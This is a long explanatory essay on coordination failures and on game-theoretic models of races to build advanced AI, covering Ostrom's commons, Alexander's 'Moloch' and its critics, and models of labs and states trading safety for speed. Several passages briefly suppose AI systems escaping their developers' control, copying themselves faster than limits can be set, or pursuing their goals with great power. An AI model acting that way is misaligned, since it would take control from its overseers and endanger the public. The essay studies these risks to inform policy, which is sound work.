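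The failed arrangements Ostrom studied had few of the eight features. In the Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, many fishermen with different equipment and interests competed for the same fish and had no effective way to limit the catch. She considered other arrangements fragile. In Port Lameron Harbor, Nova Scotia, for example, fishers defended a stretch of sea against outsiders, but the Canadian government did not recognize their rules. Ostrom's cases show that people can manage a shared resource without either private plots or a King of the Lake, but not how often they succeed, because she looked for arrangements that had lasted.

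Social divisions can also weaken enforcement. Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty studied primary schools and wells in western Kenya, a case Wolitzky reviews. In ethnically mixed areas, schools had less money and worse buildings, and people took worse care of wells. School committee minutes also recorded fewer sanctions there, such as pressing parents who owed fees or suggesting that the village chief visit them. Miguel and Gugerty conclude that people can shame or punish members of their own group more easily than members of another.

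Having a large number of competitors doesn't by itself prevent cooperation. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers organizes more than 7,000 producers, who make over 90 percent of Canada's syrup. As Sugaya and Wolitzky describe, it monitors their sales. It can have an offender's sugar shack searched and the syrup impounded, and persistent offenders can eventually lose their farms. Producers seem to be restrained by these targeted penalties rather than by fear of a price war. But the federation has government backing, and because it is a cartel, its success comes partly at the expense of syrup buyers.

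### Slightly unselfish people and imperfect markets

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, the reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander assumes people are 100 percent selfish. It suggests that lowering this to 95 percent would change the outcome, but on the lake that would not be enough by itself. A farmer who switches off his filter saves $299 and costs his neighbors $999 in total. If he counts each dollar they lose as 5 cents of his own, their loss matters to him as much as losing about $50, so he still switches it off. He would keep the filter on only if he counted each of their dollars as at least 30 cents or so.

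A little concern for others can still matter in other ways, for example by making people willing to report a cheater or serve on a committee. But some apparent kindness depends on being seen. In an experiment in Kampala that Wolitzky describes, people dividing money favored members of their own ethnic group when the recipient could see who they were, but treated both groups alike when they were anonymous. The experimenters interpreted this as fear of punishment from their own group rather than greater concern for it.

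The Nintil reply also proposes a contract for the farmers. Each promises to run a filter, the contract takes effect only if all thousand sign, and a court fines anyone who breaks it. All of them should sign, because each would earn $700 with the contract and nothing without it. Mike could no longer profit by breaking the pact while the others keep it, but he could refuse to sign until the other 999 pay him, and each of them would be better off paying any sum up to $700 than losing the contract. Alexander could also answer that a contract backed by a court is coordination, the restraint he already calls good. But a court that enforces contracts is much less powerful than a Gardener, which counts against his claim that only a Gardener will do.

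Another objection is that real markets are not perfectly competitive. In a perfectly competitive market, many firms sell identical goods, anyone can enter, and everyone has all the relevant information, so a firm has no spare profit to pay for higher wages. Actual firms have some room for choice. They also merge with rivals, as PayPal did with Elon Musk's X.com in 2000. The Nintil reply cites studies that found no race to the bottom in pollution control, although it concedes that there is some evidence of one in labor regulation.

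In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2019) goes through Alexander's fourteen examples and finds that nearly all have stopped well short of disaster. Many families spend a reasonable amount on housing, almost all cells are free of cancer, and Europe and Japan spend so little on defense that the United States complains. Scientists have worked together to expose bad statistics. His only exception is Congress, though he can imagine it being worse. These examples are good evidence against the belief that everything must already be terrible, but they don't show which restraint is responsible in each case or how long it will last.

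Jonah Wilberg argues in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* that examples of cooperation don't refute Alexander unless critics can show that abundance isn't the cause, since Alexander already grants that people now live in a time of abundance. Wilberg asks whether the best examples all come from the modern age, when people have been burning fossil fuels. Törbel's grazing rule is a good counterexample, since the villagers kept it for centuries before industry made anyone there rich. Mowshowitz likewise points out that people had plenty worth valuing before they escaped the Malthusian trap, in which population grows until most people are at subsistence. Still, we can't tell from a few old villages how much of today's cooperation would survive a return to poverty.

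### Cooperators who mostly meet each other

Wilberg thinks Alexander's essay is best understood as a claim about evolution. In his model, each person is by nature either a cooperator or a defector. People meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and those who earn more leave more offspring. If x is the share of cooperators, then with Skyrms's payoffs a cooperator earns 3x + 1(1 − x), or 1 + 2x, on average, and a defector earns 4x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + 2x. Defectors always earn 1 more, so unless everyone starts as a cooperator, cooperators dwindle toward zero, as the artists do among Alexander's rats.

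This result depends on players meeting at random. Suppose instead that a fraction r of meetings pair players of the same type, and the rest are random. In the matched meetings, a cooperator earns 3 and a defector earns 2, so the cooperator is ahead by 1. In the random meetings, the cooperator is behind by 1, as before. The cooperator's overall advantage is r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1, so cooperators multiply if r is above one half.

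Biologists call the general condition Hamilton's rule. Cooperation spreads if rb is greater than c, where c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains. In Skyrms's game, a cooperator loses 1 and the other player gains 2, so the threshold for r is again one half. William Hamilton derived the rule for relatives, who are likely to share the same genes, but r can also rise when neighbors stay put or when people are free to leave a bad partner and look for a better one.

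To choose partners well, people need to know how others have behaved. Online marketplaces such as eBay provide ratings, so a seller who cheats one buyer may lose many future buyers. Wolitzky describes two weaknesses of such systems. A cheater can return under a new name, so newcomers may have to accept worse terms until they prove themselves. People may also hesitate to report a cheater who can retaliate. In 2006 and 2007, eBay sellers often gave a buyer a bad rating soon after getting one from that buyer, and in 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers do this.

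Sorting of this kind protects cooperators only if the benefits of cooperation stay mostly among them. Suppose 500 farms on the lake use filters and do business only with one another. Each still earns $200 a month, while each of the 500 polluters earns $500, because they all use the same water. The clean farms would need a lake of their own or some power over the polluters. Sorting also fails to protect cooperators from other harms that reach everyone. A careful AI developer can refuse to work with careless ones, but that won't protect it from a disaster they cause. Studies of games with many players suggest that neighborhoods and networks still help a little when the benefits are shared, but less than in games between pairs.

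### Whether "Moloch" explains anything

*Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, makes a different complaint, which is that naming a god for the lack of ways to cooperate explains nothing. One character blames most suffering, including deaths from diseases that nobody can cure yet, on Mot, the Canaanite god of death, who stands for the technology people don't have. His friend objects that nothing is holding technology back. Inventing things is just hard, and not having them is the normal state. The first man agrees and says the same is true of coordination. People have to invent ways to cooperate, such as the limited liability company, and then spend years building trust, settling details and guarding against abuse.

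The term "Moloch" doesn't explain a problem when it only means that people have failed to coordinate. Saying that Moloch keeps scientists using weak statistics adds nothing to the observation that they would all prefer stricter methods but haven't switched. A useful explanation would include what is stopping them, such as journals that prefer striking results, and what might change that.

Wilberg replies that his evolutionary model describes a single process. Unlike a lack of technology, it predicts which type will spread and which will vanish. That is a good defense of Moloch as a name for selection among competitors. But Wilberg admits that the model doesn't fit all of Alexander's examples. It also doesn't show how strong selection is in a real society, because it leaves out repeated dealings and the choice of partners. Ngo's skeptic would still keep Moloch as a rallying cry.

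### Where the argument still holds

Alexander is right that people can remain stuck in arrangements they all hate, and that ruthless competitors sometimes displace scrupulous ones. But his claim that this continues until nothing else of value is left is weak for most of his everyday examples. Colleagues, neighboring farmers and firms in the same trade usually deal with each other again, and they can often identify and penalize cheaters without ruining everyone else. They may need a court, or a government that respects their rules, but they don't need a single power over everything.

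The claim that competition destroys what people value is stronger where nobody can escape the harm or exclude those who cause it. All countries share the atmosphere, for example, and no one can expel a country from it. The claim is strongest where competitors can also multiply freely. Ostrom's communities controlled who could use the resource, but minds that copy themselves could add new users faster than anyone could agree on limits. The critics don't refute this part of the argument. The Nintil reply sets aside emulated minds and superintelligence as problems it can't solve, and Mowshowitz says that humanity's record of muddling through wouldn't protect people from an AI with enough power to pursue its goals.

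Future punishment also can't deter a move that ends the game. If breaking an agreement let one AI company win so completely that its rivals could never punish it, δ would in effect be zero.

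## How a race to be first can lower safety

A company has a reason to avoid causing a disaster even if its rivals wouldn't punish it, but competition can weaken that reason. Testing a model, fixing its faults and delaying its release take time and staff that could go into building the next one, so a careful developer is slower. When the first to finish takes most of the prize, a developer can lose nearly all of it through even a short delay. It may then accept dangers it would refuse if it had no rivals.

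The physicists who built the atomic bomb had this problem. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance that a nuclear explosion would set off the oceans and end mankind. Later he was willing to go ahead if the risk was below about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

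### A leader, a laggard and the gap between them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work refers back to. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, and only its level of safety affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

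A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, both know this, and e is 0.5. To overtake the leader, the laggard has to be less safe by at least 0.2, the gap in capability. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard's expected payoff is about s − 0.2 if it overtakes and 0.5s if it lets the leader win. These are equal when s is 0.4. If s were any higher, the laggard would overtake, so the leader settles for 0.4 and wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e were 1 and the gap were the same, the leader's safety would be only 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent.

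With e at 0.5, this is a coordination failure. On average the leader gets 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. If the laggard held back while the leader took full precautions, the leader would get 1 and the laggard 0.5, so both would sign a binding agreement to do that. Without one, the laggard could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. But with e at 1, the laggard gets nothing from the leader's success and has no reason to sign.

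To find the average risk, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
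| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the case where nobody knows anything, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if the team would have won anyway, and with n teams the chance of that is 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and its precautions matter only if it does.

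Greater hostility also raises the risk, because teams mind losing more. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, since a team that learns a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. But knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, as in the second row of the table. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, so adding teams can make the race safer. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

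The highest estimates of risk depend on extreme hostility. A company would hardly consider losing its market to a safe rival as bad as a catastrophe. With e at 0.1, two teams, μ at 1 and all capabilities known, the chance of disaster falls to about 10 percent. High values of e are more plausible for governments that think a rival would use AI to dominate them.

### Luck and secrecy

In this first model the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, and 98 percent of the time if m is 20.

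More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety does more to improve a state's chances of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy makes a race safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with hostility at 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time. In less decisive races, openness is safer.

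This is hard to apply to AI because nobody has a good way to measure m. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect rapid, predictable progress probably believe the race is decisive. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily on the project.

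Their Cold War cases are less convincing. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. That fits the prediction for close rivals who know where they stand. Soviet leaders also exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force came to believe it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. If mistaken fear of being behind had been the main cause, the buildup should have slowed then. Instead, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

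The paper also considers the case where the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, for example because both states run dangerous tests. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and relies on the other for the rest. Suppose neither state knows its capability, hostility is 0.9, and each would choose less than full safety if only the winner's precautions counted. If both states' precautions count equally instead, each chooses a level of safety 45 percent lower.

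### Dividing an industry among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

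A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose evenly matched firms each have a chance of winning proportional to their speed, and one moves enough money out of safety to work 10 percent faster. Against one rival, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 52.4 percent. Against nine rivals, it rises from 10 percent to 10.9 percent, a gain a little over a third as large. But the extra danger from the firm's own AI matters only if the firm wins, which is about a fifth as likely against nine rivals as against one. Adding rivals therefore reduces the expected danger from its own AI by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit of cutting safety.

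The model also has a critical market size. When the number of firms exceeds it, the danger has grown so much that the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms keep racing anyway because others are racing, and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they were in the market.

Suppose building AGI safely has a payoff of 10 for the winner, a catastrophe has a payoff of −20 for every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. The expected payoff from winning is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. A firm that loses or stays out gets −8, because it bears the same risk without the prize. Every firm would rather that nobody built AGI, which would leave them all at 0. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm is better off trying to build it first.

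*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues similarly that, with AGI, a catastrophe shared by all competitors cancels out of each one's decision whether to race. This holds only if a firm's decision doesn't change the danger. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the firm stays out, and that joining raises it to 40 percent but gives the firm an even chance of winning. Staying out is then worth −4 and joining −5, so the firm should stay out. A developer that says the technology is coming anyway therefore also has to consider how much its own entry would add to the danger.

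Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, while the effect on safety also depends on the number of firms. In an industry below the critical size, more resources can make AGI safer because firms have more to spend on precautions, but above that size they make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms.

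Polborn had reached a different conclusion in his own earlier model, where two competitors are the most dangerous number and adding more reduces recklessness, at least when firms value the prize much less than they fear a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. In Polborn's model, the risk depends on the least careful developer, even if that developer loses the race. A firm that becomes more reckless than all its rivals endangers itself no matter how many there are, but it gains less from doing so as their number grows. However, the model always has another equilibrium in which no firm takes any precautions.

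In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that adding labs makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given speed stays the same. If every new lab adds its own danger, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Gan also estimates how much danger racing might add. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their research effort at the level best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions that the model does not test. The large benefit of slowing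 down also depends on how much the labs learn in the meantime. In Gan's main case, each month of safety research lowers the danger at every later stage by about 8 percent.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that they may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience. Waiting is attractive only if being second isn't too great a disadvantage, so firms are less likely to wait too long in a race that the first firm wins outright.

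### How people behaved in a small AI race

All these models assume that developers calculate their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports what people did in such a game. The main analysis covers 172 pairs of participants recruited online, each playing the part of a company in a technology race.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won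 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

Unsafe choices also carried a risk of a setback. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment, and one who did so half the time faced half of it. The risk applied only to players who won or tied, and a setback cost them everything they had earned in the game. These are the average totals for players who made the same choice in every round:

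| Maximum risk | Each of two Safe players | Each of two Unsafe players | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe earn more than two who always choose Safe. That makes the game a Deadlock rather than a dilemma, so a high rate of Unsafe play does not show that people failed to coordinate. At 60 and 90 percent, the total payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt, but players could change their choice from round to round, so always choosing Safe is no longer an equilibrium. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. This earns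 about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

The researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both treatments. The researchers also expected a person's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

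They added the 10 percent treatment later, and participants in it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other treatments is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups differed a lot in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the analyzed participants at 10 percent risk and 23 percent at 60 percent risk.

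After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. In the two most detailed analyses, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the model they had registered in advance, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

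The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title refers to it. In one detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step further behind was associated with about 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048). In the other detailed analysis, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). In simpler analyses, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The researchers found all these patterns by exploring the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

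Even if the patterns are real, the experiment can't show how much competition makes companies take risks. Every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize, so there was no group without competitive pressure to compare them with. An Unsafe choice also risked a setback only for the player who made it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt rivals and the public. And a person choosing alone for a possible £2 is a poor model of a company that answers to regulators and has its reputation and billions of dollars at stake.

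The copying is still relevant to companies, because it suggests how a race could speed up even if nobody in it likes risk. If one developer cuts a safety test, another may see this and do the same, and both are then more likely to do it again. Copying could also make a race safer, since participants were more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had chosen it.

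## When rivals would rather slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard.

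If both men mean what they say, they are describing a stag hunt, in which each company is content to pause as long as the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would also like everyone to slow down, but it would race ahead once the others paused. But a company planning to race ahead would have every reason to give the same answers.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a safety treaty between the United States and China was fanciful. In his view, any government that fears superintelligence will also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Either side could break out of an agreement, and fear that the other might do so would be enough to wreck it. He added that climate treaties, which should be far easier, had not gone well.

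Hunter Ash, writing on social media in 2026, rejected comparing AI to nuclear weapons. A country can build a nuclear arsenal and deter attacks without using it, because its enemies fear retaliation. But those who fear AI think that building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. A country that doesn't build one therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds one that works. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

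*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes both men and reads both as claiming that each side does better by building, whatever the other does, although both sides would prefer that neither built. The essay argues that this is true only when the danger is small enough.

### A threshold between the two games

In the essay's model, each side can pause or build. If neither builds, nothing changes, and both get 0. If one side builds, it keeps control of its AI with probability 1 − q, in which case it gains W and its rival loses W. With probability q it loses control, and both sides get −D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The gains from winning and the losses from losing then average out to zero, which leaves only the danger. These are one side's average payoffs:

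| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 (R) | −(1 − q)W − qD (S) |
| **Build** | (1 − q)W − qD (T) | −qD (P) |

Against a rival that builds, building is always better, because the danger is there anyway and the builder at least has a chance to win. Which game it is therefore depends on what a side would do if it knew the other would pause. Building then pays only if (1 − q)W is more than qD, which means that q is below

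W/(W + D).

Below this threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. With W at 10 and D at 90, the payoffs are:

| Chance of losing control (q) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | −5 | 0 | −13.5 | −22 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

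Ash's figure of 50 percent is correct only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good. For someone who thinks a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent risk is enough. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement should be possible in game-theoretic terms.

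The essay accepts that building nuclear weapons may have been a prisoner's dilemma, since a country with a bomb could take things from a country without one. Using them was different, because when each side can retaliate, both prefer peace, though each would still rather strike than wait if it were sure the other was about to attack. The AI race has the same structure, except that racing is a bad idea because the racer's own machine might get out of control, rather than because the enemy would retaliate.

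The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because it comes from comparing building with pausing when the rival pauses, and nobody loses to a rival that pauses.

The ratio of D to W is harder to defend than the algebra. One reader of the essay objected that a leader might expect superintelligence to determine whether he dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Such a person could consider winning nearly as good as a catastrophe is bad, which would put his threshold close to 50 percent. The author replied that heads of government probably don't think about life extension this way, though heads of AI companies "very well might". We can't measure either quantity, and a company's ratio may be very different from the public's.

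Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the racers' premise that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a race raises the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. An argument for a large W is therefore also, in part, an argument for a large D.

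### How much trust a pause requires

Like one of Aumann's hunters, a side that would like to pause has to consider how likely its rival is to do the same. Let p be that chance. Compared with pausing, building is worth an extra (1 − q)W whatever the rival does. It turns 0 into a win against a rival that pauses, and a loss into an even chance against one that builds. Building costs qD, but only if the rival would have paused, since otherwise the danger exists already. Pausing is therefore the better choice only if pqD is greater than (1 − q)W, or

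p > (1 − q)W/(qD).

With D at nine times W, the minimum p that justifies pausing is 63 percent when q is 15 percent, and 44 percent when q is 20 percent. At the threshold, where q is 10 percent, a side would have to be certain that its rival will pause. A side that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts p at 50 percent, should pause only if q is above about 18 percent. When q is between 10 and 18 percent, an agreement would hold once both sides believed in it, but neither would pause if it thought the other only 50 percent likely to do so.

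Aschenbrenner's fear of being left behind raises the trust a country needs before it will pause. Suppose the harm from losing is 30 instead of 10, while W and D stay the same. The threshold is still 10 percent, but building now gives more protection against a rival that builds. The required trust therefore rises from 63 to 77 percent when q is 15 percent, and from 44 to 62 percent when q is 20 percent. A country that dreads losing could sincerely prefer a mutual pause and still refuse to pause because it doesn't trust its rival enough.

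All these figures are based on the assumption that both sides choose once, at the same time and without seeing each other's choice. A side that could watch its rival and change course quickly would need less trust, because pausing when its rival didn't would do it less harm.

### When the parties disagree about the danger

So far both sides have had the same q. Suppose instead that a worried side puts it at 20 percent and an optimist puts it at 5 percent, with W at 10 and D at 90 for both. The optimist expects to gain 5 by building against a rival that pauses, so it builds whatever its rival does. The worried side can foresee this. It expects −26 if it pauses alone and −18 if it builds too, so it builds, although it considers the race a terrible idea. Reassuring the optimist that its rival will pause wouldn't help, because the optimist isn't building out of fear of being cheated. It would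 have to change its mind about the danger before it would pause.

Merely suspecting such a disagreement can have the same effect. If both sides in fact put q at 15 percent, each needs to be 63 percent sure that the other will pause before it will pause itself. A side that sees a 40 percent chance that its rival is an optimist can be at most 60 percent sure, so it builds. Both sides would gain a good deal from learning that they agree.

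Disagreement is more awkward when each side trusts its own engineers more than the other's. Suppose each believes that it has an 8 percent chance of losing control and that its rival has a 30 percent chance. Each then expects to gain 2 by building while the other pauses, so both are in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet both expect −16 from a race and would be much better off if neither built. If they agreed on the average of the two figures, a 19 percent risk whoever won, they would be in a stag hunt.

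*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, calls the extra motive in such cases a "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the safety difference a developer sees between itself and its rival, or 19.8 in this example. The premium grows with a developer's fear of catastrophe, so the most frightened developers can end up racing hardest. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

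The premium applies only if the rival would otherwise build. With the numbers above, building beats pausing by 18 if the rival builds, but by only 2 if the rival pauses. A developer that says it must win because others are careless should therefore be among the most eager for everyone to stop, and nearly willing to stop first.

### When running is simply a mistake

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, had been making related arguments for years. In a 2023 article for Time, she compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. But one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that although sprinting may break the ice, he can probably do it more carefully than Bob.

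In her picture, a second runner adds weight, an effect the threshold model leaves out. If joining a race adds enough danger, pausing is best whatever the rival does, so neither trust nor a treaty is needed, and anyone who races has miscalculated. With the same W and D as before and a 20 percent risk from one builder, this holds if a second builder raises the risk to 30 percent, but not if the risk rises only to 25 percent.

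Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that even if these companies act as if they are racing, and say they are, that doesn't establish what their incentives are. Champions may play chess as hard as they can, but if the only prizes are for checkers, they aren't in a chess tournament in the sense that matters. Similarly, several cities may be dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get a bigger one, but whether that is wise depends on what is inside the horses.

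This matters for coordination because people who believe that everyone has an overwhelming incentive to race won't bother asking others to stop. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) objects to picturing coordination as a world government that makes everyone cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. She points out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. She also lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. For example, countries have barely pursued human cloning, even though it might have made them more competitive and, as far as she knows, they never explicitly agreed not to.

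Such cases are good evidence that economic pressure doesn't force people to develop every useful technology. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because no government believed that the first country to clone people would dominate all the others. Grace says that the real game is more complicated than simple models of it, and depends on factors such as how much a slower pace improves safety.

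### Models in which the race goes ahead anyway

Two studies from the American research organization RAND model a race between the United States and China and reach less hopeful conclusions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AGI. Each chooses either a careful pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. A careful country facing an accelerating one wins the race with probability x, which is below one half.

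Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent. Each country expects 60 if both are careful and 60 − c if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it expects 80 − c and its rival expects 40 − c. A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains 20 and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 20 and a stag hunt if it is above 20. In general, the dividing line is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra prize a country can expect to win by accelerating.

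This is much the same result as the essay's, though its title suggests the opposite. The gloomier tone comes partly from the assumption that AGI is bound to arrive, which rules out a full pause. Abraham and colleagues also stress that in every version of their model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. They think countries will have an incentive to rush until they can verify each other's restraint and make the danger common knowledge. They assume that both countries see the risks and benefits alike, and say the result could change if they don't.

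They also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each. Suppose both countries stay careful until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If c is 10, the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. With many rounds, though, if profits before AGI arrives are the same at either pace, a cheater gains the extra 20 only if AGI arrives before the other country responds, but is certain to lose the 10 eventually. Restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below one half. An agreement could therefore work while AGI is some way off and then fail as it approaches, which is close to what Aschenbrenner fears.

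In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) lets the two countries sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. "Wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes each make matters worse when added to the model. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

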